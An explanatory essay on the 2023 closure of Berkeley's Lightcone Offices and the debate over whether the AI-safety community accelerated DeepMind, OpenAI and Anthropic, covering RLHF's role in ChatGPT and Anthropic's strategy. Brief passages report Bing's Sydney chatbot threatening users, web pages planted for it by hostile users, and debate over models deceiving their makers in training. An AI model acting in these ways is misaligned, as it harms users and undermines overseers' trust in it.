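# "Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices": a 2023 critique of AI-safety community strategy, and the replies to it

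## What were the Lightcone Offices, and why did their founders close them?

The Lightcone Offices were a free shared workspace in Berkeley, California, for people trying to reduce the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Lightcone Infrastructure, a small organisation that also runs the internet forum LessWrong, opened them in August 2021 and closed them on 24 March 2023. Ten days before the closure, Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, and his colleague Ben Pace published the internal messages in which they had explained the decision to the people who worked there. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), they wrote that they feared the community they had spent years serving might be making the world more dangerous, partly by speeding up the AI companies it worried about, and that they no longer wanted to help all of it grow.

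### The people and the money

Lightcone grew out of LessWrong, a forum Eliezer Yudkowsky founded for essays on how to reason well and on the danger that machines smarter than people might wipe out humanity. By 2015, according to the EA Forum's history of the site, activity had fallen to a fraction of its peak. Habryka assembled a full-time team that relaunched the forum in late 2017. In *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!*, Habryka (2021) explained that the team was changing its name because its work had expanded to include making grants, running events, supporting other forums and providing office space in the San Francisco Bay Area. LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021) dates the announcement to 1 October 2021, slightly after the offices opened.

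The rationality community consists of the people and institutions that grew up around LessWrong and Yudkowsky's writing. Effective altruism (EA) is a separate movement whose members try to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. Some of them work on malaria or farm animals. Others, called longtermists, give great weight to the interests of future generations, so they work to prevent human extinction and see AI as one of the main threats. The rationality and EA communities both overlap with AI safety researchers, and Habryka and Pace called these overlapping groups, including their funders and organisations, "the ecosystem".

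Lightcone depended on grants from that ecosystem. The team listed its 2022 income in the comments on the EA Forum copy of the post. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave $4.5 million. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave $4 million in three payments, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $1 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, lent Lightcone about $16.5 million to buy the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel, and another $3.3 million for construction.

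### The offices, their users and their cost

Lightcone opened the offices in rooms rented from WeWork, a shared-office company, because nobody yet knew whether people wanted such a place. The offices were running within three weeks. For about a year afterwards, the team paid about one and a half times the rent it needed to, because it was still looking for a permanent home and wanted to be able to leave at two months' notice.

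The offices were in demand. Habryka estimated that 500 to 600 people used them in all, based on keycard records for 2022 and allowing for guests, parties and the months the records left out. Over 100 people had more or less permanent access. FAR, which does alignment research, had its main office there, as did AI Impacts, which studies the likely course of AI, and a start-up, Encultured. Many trainees from SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, came for two and a half months. One person who spent that summer in the offices wrote in the comments that they had learned more than three times as fast because they had so many researchers to talk to. This is only their own impression, but the offices existed to provide that sort of benefit.

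Since the desks were free, Lightcone had to decide who got one. Pace wrote that the team admitted people whose work on extinction risk it respected, as well as people and organisations in good standing in the ecosystem, such as those with widely read research or a major grant. It kept out people many others would find repellent or frightening, and people it believed had broken important norms, for instance by lying. He wrote that over the last twelve months he had mostly chosen people on the basis of good standing. Lightcone was therefore largely relying on the ecosystem's judgement of who deserved support, and the offices' value depended on how good that judgement was.

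Habryka said the offices cost $70,000 a month for rent, $35,000 a month for food and drink, about $5,000 a month for contractors, and perhaps $75,000 a year of Lightcone's core staff time.

| Item | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $70,000 | $840,000 |
| Food and drink | $35,000 | $420,000 |
| Contractors | $5,000 | $60,000 |
| Core staff time | $6,250 | $75,000 |
| Total | $116,250 | $1,395,000 |

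A LessWrong commenter calculated the total as $185,000 a month, or $2.22 million a year, by mistakenly counting the yearly staff cost as a monthly one. A table in the EA Forum comments gives the same wrong total, although the rows above it list the staff cost correctly. Lightcone estimated that it spent closer to $3 million over the life of the offices, more than the correct rate of $116,250 a month implies, because it rented a second floor for five or six months. That raised the rent to about $140,000 a month and increased food spending too. The estimate is roughly consistent with the monthly rate, since about twenty months at $116,250 comes to $2.3 million and the second floor added about $400,000 in rent alone. Pace then added roughly $136,000 for furniture, half of which he expected to reuse.

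### From October 2022 to March 2023

The post combines texts written at different times. The longest part, a list of reasons for gloom, dates from October 2022. Habryka and Pace posted that list and the rest of the text to the offices' Slack, a workplace chat system, on 26 January 2023. Two events between those dates had changed how Habryka saw his worries.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, when the exchange could not pay customers who asked for their money. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among EA's largest and best-known donors, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Lightcone lost the source of about two fifths of its grant income for 2022. After the closure, Scott Alexander reported in *Open Thread 282* that the organisation was running low on money, with hotel renovations more expensive and grants scarcer than it had expected. Neither founder gave a shortage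 of money as a reason for closing, and both wrote about trust instead. Habryka thought FTX was unusual in its scale but not in its causes, which he described as a loose relationship to honesty and a willingness to pursue plans on naive consequentialist grounds, meaning that the hoped-for results seem to excuse the means. He later commented that he had held concerns about FTX before the collapse but felt intimidated and did not spread them widely, and that he counted this among the worst mistakes of his career.

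OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which troubled some people who wanted AI to be safe. Their concern rests on a distinction that runs through the whole dispute. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, while capabilities research makes them more capable, whatever the effect on safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) contributes to both. People rate or compare a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and they then adjust the first model until its answers score well. Alignment researchers worked on RLHF to get models to do what people want, but it also makes models pleasant enough to sell.

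In a comment that he linked from the January messages, Habryka argued that RLHF was about the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier language model. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities research as much as some $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. In October he had written that RLHF would lead to products that pull money into AI, and by January he believed this had happened.

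Whether such an episode counts against the ecosystem depends on its counterfactual effect, the difference it made compared with what would have happened otherwise. If a researcher publishes a method one month before a rival would have, the field has moved forward by a month, however famous the method becomes. Habryka was concerned about the effect on timelines, the field's word for estimates of how long it will take to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most work (often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI). He thought more time improved humanity's chances, so he considered shorter timelines harmful.

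### Why the founders closed them

Pace's announcement gave the tenants eight weeks' notice. He had already interviewed the leaders of the three resident organisations and 13 other people, for about 45 minutes each. He heard about benefits he had not known of, which made him more hopeful about building things for the community in future. Lightcone had planned to move the offices into the Rose Garden Inn but decided against it because, Pace said, it wanted a clean break and a chance to renegotiate its relationship with the whole ecosystem.

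In the reasoning Pace posted, Habryka said the offices helped the existing ecosystem grow and move faster. He thought this was worth doing only if the ecosystem was roughly on track to solve the problems it had set itself, because otherwise the help would take it further in the wrong direction. He had doubted for some time that it was on track, and the FTX collapse had added a good deal to his doubt. He now thought it likely enough that building for the ecosystem did harm that he could not justify the effort and money Lightcone was spending to grow it "pretty indiscriminately".

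Given the considerable cost, this requires only a large enough chance that the ecosystem is net-negative, meaning that it does more harm than good overall. Habryka did not put a number on that chance. He also wrote that he respected many of the people involved, and that in many futures, perhaps most, he would return to the work with new conviction.

He put the argument more bluntly that September in *Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad for the world*, a written conversation with kave. He said that if he affected the world mainly by strengthening the ecosystem, and the ecosystem was bad, then his work had negative expected value and he should "just go home or something". kave had thought the natural conclusion was that Habryka should work on fixing the ecosystem. Habryka replied that his efforts mostly made it stronger, and he doubted that his steering would have much effect.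 He also called the closing post "OK" but said his thinking had changed a lot since.

Habryka and Pace gave many reasons for this loss of trust. Habryka wrote that people worried about AI had been responsible for a large part of the progress towards AGI, had helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had made others keener to race by talking about the danger. He found much alignment research suspiciously hard to tell from capabilities research, and thought many of its practitioners were mainly trying to make the field look legitimate. He thought Anthropic's plan seemed to rest on trusting its leaders. He feared that RLHF would make unaligned systems look aligned, so that people took the problem less seriously. He described a community of inner circles and status anxiety, and said some researchers thought more clearly once they had left Berkeley. Influential people had asked him to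 delete LessWrong posts, including some that criticised OpenAI, without arguing against them in public. He considered slowing AI down one of the best hopes, but said it was hard even to discuss. He also criticised himself for making LessWrong respectable, perhaps at the expense of candour, and for giving in to pressure to keep interesting but awkward people out of the offices. Pace added that EA was filling with careerists, that its members increasingly wrote to signal allegiance, and that money and talent went to projects such as FTX, OpenAI and Anthropic while other organisations, which he valued more, closed or went without support.

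Both men qualified their claims. Habryka wrote that he was not confident about the details of the FTX comparison and was "quite uncertain" whether a world without the three companies would be better. He also suggested that he might have written his list because he felt alienated as his surroundings became more professional, and was finding clever reasons to prefer the old days. Pace warned that he had drafted his message in a hurry. Both were still changing their minds when they wrote, so a sentence quoted on its own can easily sound more settled than it was.

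### How readers received the post

The post appeared on LessWrong on 14 March 2023 and on the EA Forum a few hours later. Under the forums' weighted voting, it later had 337 points on LessWrong and 242 on the EA Forum. Many commenters, including some who disagreed with the diagnosis, praised the founders for giving up a large project over doubts about its effects. One complained that the possibility of EA and the rationality community being "incredibly net negative" was a strange thing to bury in a notice about office space. A member of the Lightcone team replied that this was partly deliberate. The team was still working out what it thought, did not feel ready to write an official position, and had published what it could release quickly without agonising over the wording. Another reader wanted Habryka's list and Pace's remarks on the ecosystem reissued as a standalone document, modelled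 on Luther's theses.

A long thread on the EA Forum discussed William MacAskill, the philosopher who helped found EA. Pace had listed MacAskill's career as a public intellectual among the projects he mistrusted, and Habryka supported him with detailed criticism of MacAskill's time running the Centre for Effective Altruism. After talking to MacAskill, Habryka withdrew some of this criticism in the same thread, including the claim that MacAskill had been largely absent from the job, but stood by most of the rest.

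Readers discussed the post again during LessWrong's yearly review, in which users judge how well older posts have lasted. *The 2023 LessWrong Review* (Raemon, 2024) opened the round for 2023 posts on 4 December 2024. One commenter thought none of Lightcone's community updates from that year belonged in the review, because they were mainly of interest to insiders and did not try to teach general lessons. Another replied that the review was deliberately open-ended, and that which community institutions are good to build is a timeless question even if the post that raises it is not timeless. A third was mildly against including the post because it starts with statistics about a defunct Berkeley office and leaves the material on AI and community building until the end. That criticism of the layout is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the post's charges are true.

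LessWrong users wrote 6,264 posts in 2023, of which 662 were nominated and 50 entered the permanent "best of" collection, according to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*. The closing post ranked 146th, so it was not included. Writers on both forums have still kept linking to it, in posts on interpretability research, on truth-seeking in EA and, as late as November 2025, on when to tell people that something is not going to work out.

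## Did the AI-safety community speed up the frontier labs?

Habryka thought the community had sped up AI in four ways: by helping to found the frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable models), by developing RLHF, by doing alignment research that also advanced capabilities, and by talking about the danger in ways that drew people into the race. He documented none of this in the post and described the combined effect on timelines only as "quite large". The community's part in these events is fairly easy to show. Most of the replies were about how much later the events would have happened without the community, which is much harder to say.

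### The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

DeepMind found its first major investor through Yudkowsky's circle. In 2010 two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's research institute. Through the conference they met Peter Thiel, one of the institute's main donors, who invested in DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, who later lent Lightcone the money for its hotel, also invested. Few investors then would have considered a company that openly aimed at AGI, so the introduction to Thiel may have mattered a lot. But Hassabis had already run a games studio and had a plan and partners before he met Thiel, and nobody knows how long he would have taken to find another backer.

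For OpenAI, talk of AI's dangers seems to have mattered more than the community's money. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be better if Google did not build it first. They launched OpenAI that December. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He may have been teasing a prominent critic, but he was in a position to know. This is the best support for Habryka's claim that warnings about AI drew people into the race to build it.

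The community's money came later, when Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI and its own executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. It disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The two organisations were close, but OpenAI was already over a year old and had other large sources of money.

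An EA Forum commenter who had reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". The commenter thought OpenAI would more likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have raised funds and set up its profit-making arm before 2019, which would mean the grant slightly delayed OpenAI's commercial turn. Another commenter replied that a grant can matter even if the lab would have started without it. They compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. On those invented numbers, $30 million gives a lab with no other money a 26% chance of at least one success, but adds almost nothing for a lab that can already afford a thousand draws. OpenAI's first backers had pledged up to $1 billion, though it is unclear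 how much of that was available to OpenAI.

Money may also be a poor measure of how much the safety community helped OpenAI. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI gained the public backing of a major safety funder from the deal instead. That backing could have helped OpenAI recruit people who would otherwise have kept away. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

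The links to Anthropic are much stronger. *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (AI Business, 2021) reported that Dario and Daniela Amodei had left OpenAI with at least nine colleagues, that Tallinn led their first funding round, and that Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, took part. Anthropic said Sam Bankman-Fried led its next round, in which Tallinn invested again. It is hard to imagine the company starting as it did without these people. Still, its founders were already building frontier models at OpenAI, and many might have stayed there. Anthropic's effect on timelines therefore depends on whether the same people move the field faster at two competing companies than they would have at one.

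One LessWrong commenter accepted Habryka's claim for Anthropic but doubted it for OpenAI and DeepMind, which seems about right. For OpenAI, they remembered only an argument that effective altruists had held conferences where the founders talked, and they thought this was very different from showing that OpenAI would not exist without EA. For DeepMind, they vaguely recalled that Yudkowsky had accidentally persuaded one of the founders to work on AGI, and asked whether there was any other evidence. The story of Thiel's investment is further evidence, but it doesn't show that DeepMind depended on the community.

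Counterfactual credit is also easy to misread, because different people's shares need not add up to 100%. If two people found a company and neither would have done it alone, each gets full counterfactual credit for it. So Yudkowsky, Thiel and Hassabis could all have been necessary to DeepMind. The community could likewise have been necessary without being the main cause, and it would still bear some responsibility even if other causes were necessary too.

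Another commenter thought, after a conversation with Habryka, that he suspected an acceleration of more than a decade. Habryka replied that a decade in expectation seemed "quite extreme", and put the chance that people close to the rationality community had sped AI up by that much at about 3%. A 3% chance of a ten-year acceleration would add nearly four months to the expected acceleration, about as much as the top of the range he gave for ChatGPT.

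### RLHF and the $10 billion

Christiano, who led much of the work on RLHF, has described the community's part in it. He first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real human ratings at once. Geoffrey Irving, who also wanted to make AI safe, built a larger team in 2018 to apply the method to language models. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and by the time Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021, the method seemed ready for use in products. He defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023, and Habryka challenged him in the comments.

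Christiano had written that RLHF was not very important commercially, since simpler methods worked nearly as well. Habryka found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT. When Christiano pressed him on his guess that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of extra AI investment, he explained how he got there:

- He put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion of it in start-ups and the rest in companies such as Google and Microsoft.
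- He thought investment could vary by about half from year to year, depending on markets and on which products took off.
- He attributed about half of that variation to products, which left $50 billion to $125 billion.
- The $10 billion he credited to ChatGPT is then between 8% and 20% of the part that products explain.

Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. One reader thought his total was far too high. The reader calculated that $50 billion from each of four big technology companies would pay for about 55,000 extra staff per company, when each employed roughly 100,000 to 200,000 people in all. The reader instead guessed $50 billion for the large companies together. Adding Habryka's figure for start-ups gives $150 billion. With that lower total, ChatGPT would have to account for more than a quarter of the variation due to products to support the $10 billion figure.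 That makes the figure harder to believe, but if it were true, it would be a larger share of the field's money.

Christiano's first objection was that Habryka's method would give out more credit than there was to go round. GPT-3, Google's decisions, better chips and OpenAI's existence all influenced investment too, and together they could explain only 100% of its variance. He later corrected this in Habryka's favour. Variances of independent causes add up, but the sizes of their effects do not. Suppose investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion. Its variance is the square of that, and a cause that typically moves investment by $10 billion contributes a hundredth of it:

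$$\frac{(10)^2}{(100)^2} = \frac{1}{100}$$

So there is room for a hundred independent causes of that size, whereas simple addition would allow only ten. Habryka admitted he had been thinking about the math slightly wrong. If his range of $50 billion to $125 billion is a standard deviation, a $10 billion effect explains between 0.6% and 4% of the variance, and his guess was more modest than he had made it sound.

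### How much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF?

Christiano thought ChatGPT did well mainly because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users, made it very easy to try, and released it when most people had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He argued that the public would have noticed this progress soon anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 appeared. He also thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if it had been trained on good example conversations.

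Habryka was wrong that RLHF was about the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, because ChatGPT was also built on a newer and stronger base model, GPT-3.5. A fairer comparison is between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two models that OpenAI offered to developers and that shared the newer base. OpenAI trained the earlier one to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and the later one by reinforcement learning against a model that predicted people's ratings. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. One commenter, who used these models most days, noticed a big jump from GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a much less clear one after that. Another had tested text-davinci-002 in conversation and found ChatGPT plainly better. These are impressions. The earlier model also learned from human ratings, so the comparison does not show what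 OpenAI could have done without those ratings.

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that called itself Sydney and soon began insulting and threatening users. Habryka treated this as a test of how much RLHF was worth. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney on chat transcripts without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next best method had produced a product nobody could sell. He offered to bet that Microsoft could not fix it with more supervised training alone. A commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Gwern pointed out that Sydney also searched the web, so hostile users could plant pages for it to find. In March Microsoft confirmed that Bing ran on GPT-4, a different model from ChatGPT's. Sydney and ChatGPT differed in too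 many ways for the comparison to show how much RLHF was worth. Sydney's behavior does support another commenter's narrower point that RLHF may improve good answers only a little but do much more to prevent terrible ones, which large companies care a lot about avoiding.

Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about who else would have developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Habryka noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only capabilities labs with their own RLHF systems, and that Anthropic's staff had largely come from OpenAI. Christiano answered that John Schulman's team, which he thought had built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had argued strongly that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. He asked for an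 example of a team with no ties to Christiano. DeepMind had published Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022, so OpenAI was not the only company pursuing the method before ChatGPT. But Sparrow is not the independent example Habryka asked for, because Irving, who had ties to Christiano, was one of the leaders of that work.

### From dollars to weeks

Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting investment, the $10 billion was no longer their main disagreement. Counted that way, it would be an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. They still disagreed about how the added investment affected timelines.

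| Whose estimate | What it covers | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | A 2–5% rise in total AI investment | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | The same rise in a single year only | Under 1 week |
| Christiano | The whole ChatGPT release | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The whole ChatGPT release | 8–16 weeks |
| Christiano, in a later footnote | His own work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |

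Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would aim at AGI much more directly than most AI investment, and guessed that each dollar would shorten timelines three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks. The rest of the gap between their estimates comes from the possibility that ChatGPT set off a serious race, which Habryka considered less likely but worried about more. He expected Google and Microsoft to be less careful than the existing labs, and harder to regulate once both were committed. Another commenter expected large companies to be easier to regulate, because they often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals.

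Both ranges are for ChatGPT as a whole. If RLHF deserves half the credit, as Habryka believed, then by his figures it accounts for about four to eight weeks. In the footnote he later added to his post, Christiano guessed that he was among the hundred people who had accelerated AI most in those years, but not among the top ten. He called this "a big acceleration" in some sense, though not a major downside.

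Later events support Habryka's view of the scale of the boom. UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its release, and Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half. Stanford University's AI Index counted $25.2 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2023, nearly eight times as much as in 2022. But the index also found that total private investment in AI fell that year, so some of this money probably moved from other kinds of AI. Microsoft's large new investment in OpenAI, announced in January 2023, is also hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because newspapers had reported talks between the companies in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

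Later work on training methods gives Christiano more support. In 2023 researchers led by Meta trained a model, LIMA, on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without RLHF. People judged its answers as good as or better than those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases. That is close to what Christiano had predicted for ordinary questions, though it is little evidence of how such a model handles users who try to make it misbehave. Most large labs still kept using human preferences in some form, which suggests they found them worth paying for. Neither the investment figures nor the LIMA result can show when a rival would have released something like ChatGPT, so I would not treat them as stronger support for either man.

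### Research that serves both purposes

RLHF is the clearest example of a wider problem. Habryka suspected that researchers often presented capabilities work as alignment because it earned them credit with both groups. One commenter guessed that 10% to 20% of the field was mainly trying to make alignment look legitimate, and Habryka was inclined to include all of DeepMind's safety work in that category. Rohin Shah, who worked there, agreed that a good part of his own work had that aim and defended it. But he thought it was "pretty wild" to describe the whole team that way, and listed its research on deception, interpretability and oversight. Motives do not settle whether the community sped up the labs, because someone who sincerely wants to align AI can still speed it up.

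Christiano argued that safety research should usually speed up AI progress only slightly, because safety researchers are few, are not trying to accelerate anything, and work in a field where extra effort brings diminishing returns. He also thought delay was less valuable than it seems, because people who underestimate AI for longer may invest more suddenly once they realize its potential, and because he expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers could study systems close to being dangerous. He weighed the acceleration against the research's benefits, arguing that researchers could not convincingly study how RLHF fails until somebody had made it work.

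A critic replied that Christiano's work had achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and had done harm if they would not have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or better matters a great deal in science, and that harm has to be weighed against benefits. This is a good answer, but it limits his defence, because the more replaceable his work was, the less harm it did, but also the less good.

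Christiano thought the better argument against the community was that safety-minded people had helped train large language models, with or without RLHF. Anthropic (2021) listed GPT-3 and research on scaling laws, which predict how models improve with size, among its team's earlier work. Habryka also guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. The two men's argument over RLHF may therefore have focused on the smaller part of the community's effect. The community's role in developing these models was also limited, since Google researchers with no connection to alignment invented the transformer, the design behind them, and Alec Radford introduced generative pre-training at OpenAI for reasons unrelated to alignment.

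### Who shares the blame, and how much does a faster pace matter?

Pace trusted the values of OpenAI and Anthropic less than those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, the Center for Applied Rationality, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. David Mathers objected on the EA Forum that this preference made little sense on the post's own premises. He argued that if talking about AI risk had mainly sped AI up, the institutions that had talked about it longest bore much of the responsibility. MacAskill's career would be harmful to the extent that he had spread their ideas, while the parts of EA that paid for malaria nets and campaigned for farm animals had done obvious good. Mathers admitted that he was biased, because he had been an Oxford philosopher when EA was getting started there.

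His objection does not rebut the charge that the community sped up the labs, and the history of DeepMind's funding strengthens that charge. Pace could reply that he was judging honesty and seriousness, which do not guarantee good results. That reply would be consistent, but it would make good values a poor guide to which organisations Lightcone should help, and Pace had used them as a guide.

A different commenter, Noosphere89, questioned whether the acceleration was so bad. They had lowered their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 80% to between 1% and 10%, largely because they now thought that researchers could find and fix alignment problems by trial and error, and that AI systems were unlikely to deceive their makers during training. They concluded that Lightcone's impact had been "positive and massive", although they still agreed with closing the offices. Another reader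 pointed out that easy alignment would not by itself show that Lightcone had helped. A third explained that if ordinary experimental work is enough to solve alignment, training more people to do it is worth some acceleration, but if the problem is much harder, their research does little to offset the acceleration.

Losing eight weeks matters a lot if safety researchers end up narrowly missing a solution, and very little if alignment is easy or if they would have spent those weeks on work that could not succeed. Christiano took a middle position. He thought it was an open question whether AI systems would learn to deceive their makers despite simple precautions, and that the existing arguments could make this plausible but could not justify 90% confidence. Assessing Habryka's charge therefore requires estimating both how much time was lost because of the community and how much that time mattered.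 In their exchange over ChatGPT, he and Christiano put numbers only on the first.

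## Does seeking influence inside the AI industry make AI safer?

Even if safety-minded people sped AI up, they may have gained influence in return. Many of them hoped to win the respect of AI developers and use it to steer the industry. Habryka criticised two versions of this plan. In one, researchers choose projects that make alignment look like a serious field. In the other, Anthropic builds frontier models so that it has a say in how other companies build theirs.

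### Research that makes alignment look respectable

Habryka wrote that a "really substantial fraction" of alignment researchers mainly wanted to make the field look legitimate. He thought capable people noticed this and felt deceived. He also thought this motive led researchers to argue about a project's side effects when they should have asked whether the project helped anyone align an AI.

Thomas, the commenter who put the share at 10% to 20%, sorted organisations by whether they aimed to make progress or to make the field look legitimate. The first list had MIRI, Redwood Research, Anthropic's interpretability team and most independent researchers. The second had the Center for AI Safety, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic's work on scaling laws. Thomas split the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind between the two.

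Habryka thought the legitimacy list was much too short. He added many academics, as well as people he had helped fund through the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grant-maker. The fund had paid for a lot of PhDs, and the most common reason he saw for doing one was to make the field look legitimate. Counting money and full-time staff, he estimated the balance at about 70 to 30 in favour of legitimacy.

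Another commenter suspected that the two meant different people by "the field". Thomas may have left out grant-funded PhD students who had not yet produced alignment research, and most of Anthropic's capabilities staff. The commenter guessed that this explained 10% to 30% of the gap. It would be hard for the difference in definition to explain the whole gap. If Thomas's field had 100 people, 15 of whom worked mainly on legitimacy, Habryka would have to add about 183 more, all working mainly on legitimacy, to reach 70%. So the two must also have judged some of the same people differently.

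Rohin Shah's list of his teams' projects at DeepMind included getting models to reveal what they know and monitoring their written reasoning. The only project he classed as mainly about legitimacy was a collection of examples of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but produces unintended behaviour in other situations. He put legitimacy work at about 10% of the teams' effort, or 20% while that project was running.

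Habryka said this contradicted what Shah had told him in person: that nearly all of Shah's work, and that of most people he worked with, aimed to convince others at DeepMind that the problem was real. Shah thought he had probably said this during the goal misgeneralisation project, about his collaborators on it. Habryka agreed that this was probably the explanation. But he had been asking about people's motives more than their hours, and by that measure Shah guessed the figure was between 10% and 50%. The charge against DeepMind therefore came partly from a misunderstanding, though a weaker version of it still stands. Shah thought the real disagreement was over whether the teams' experiments were useful. Someone who thinks a project is useless as research is likely to look for another reason people are doing it.

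"Legitimacy" also covered very different activities. One commenter distinguished explaining to other AI researchers why alignment matters from making alignment feel high-status so that one's own career feels safe. Habryka said he meant to include the explaining. He thought it was reasonable for some people to do this, but said that "quite crazy and bad things happen" when most of a field does it, and that it easily turns into status-seeking. Another commenter listed the tactics they had in mind, such as funding professors who describe their work as alignment, or not mentioning the fear that AI will kill everyone. They saw some good in each, but thought that leaving out this fear had made it easier for companies to tell false stories about how much they cared.

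Shah's project looks fine by this standard because he was open about its purpose. A real example of a model pursuing the wrong goal is also evidence regardless of the motive for producing it. The harm comes when funders think they are paying for progress on alignment and get public relations. Credibility does not always end up serving the labs, either. The Center for AI Safety, which Thomas had put on the legitimacy list, organised a public statement in November 2026 that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

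### The argument for a seat at the table

In the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka pointed out that most of Anthropic's staff worked on capabilities. He thought they did this partly to give the company's alignment researchers strong models to study, but more to get "a seat at the table" with the other labs. The argument for doing so has four parts:

1. Anthropic builds models as good as anyone's.
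2. This gives it influence, because other labs and governments take its views seriously.
3. When AI becomes dangerous, Anthropic behaves more carefully than its rivals, even at a cost to itself.
4. The good this does outweighs the harm of adding another competitor.

Habryka wrote that this plan "isn't inherently doomed" but that it relied heavily on trusting Anthropic's leaders. He said he was only marginally better at judging their moral character than that of FTX's leaders. If you could not trust them, he argued, Anthropic only added another company to an arms race. He was questioning his own judgement, not accusing Anthropic of fraud. His uncertainty is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic will behave more carefully when it matters, because until then outsiders can't easily tell a careful leader from one who only sounds careful.

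Pace complained that Dario Amodei, who had far more money and talent than anyone else in the field, had "barely explicated his views". Amodei seemed to him, from a distance, disastrously optimistic about how easy alignment would be. One commenter thought Habryka was being too generous, and that Anthropic's staff might simply want to build a godlike AI before anyone else.

Even a company that behaves better than its rivals can do more harm than good. One critic on LessWrong scored the average AI company at minus 100 per dollar and Anthropic at minus 75. The critic thought a superintelligence controlled by Anthropic was slightly less likely to kill everyone, but that the company made things worse overall by adding to the competition. These scores are only an opinion, but they illustrate why defenders of Anthropic need to do more than compare it favourably with OpenAI.

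### Carlsmith's defence

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy studying the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025, he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025) why he was joining Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave.

He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation. A frontier lab can study the strongest models and publish what it learns, show the public when models behave alarmingly, set standards for the industry, and argue for regulation with unusual credibility. He thinks Anthropic is especially likely to do these things, and he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits the comparison is difficult, because Anthropic's staff would be doing something else if the company didn't exist. He also thinks some people can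 do good inside a harmful company, although by default an employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing.

Some people who want to slow AI down think they can do so only from outside the labs. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but says that much of its value comes from giving researchers time to learn how to make AI safe, and that somebody has to do that research. He adds that labs can help bring about restraint, for example by sharing evidence of danger.

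Carlsmith makes large concessions. He thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He also thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and that the only viable excuse for trying is that someone else might do it anyway. One could reply that Anthropic should stop, since it wants every lab to stop. Carlsmith answers that some competitors would not follow, because they say they will carry on whatever anyone else does. This is a reasonable answer, but every company in the race can give it.

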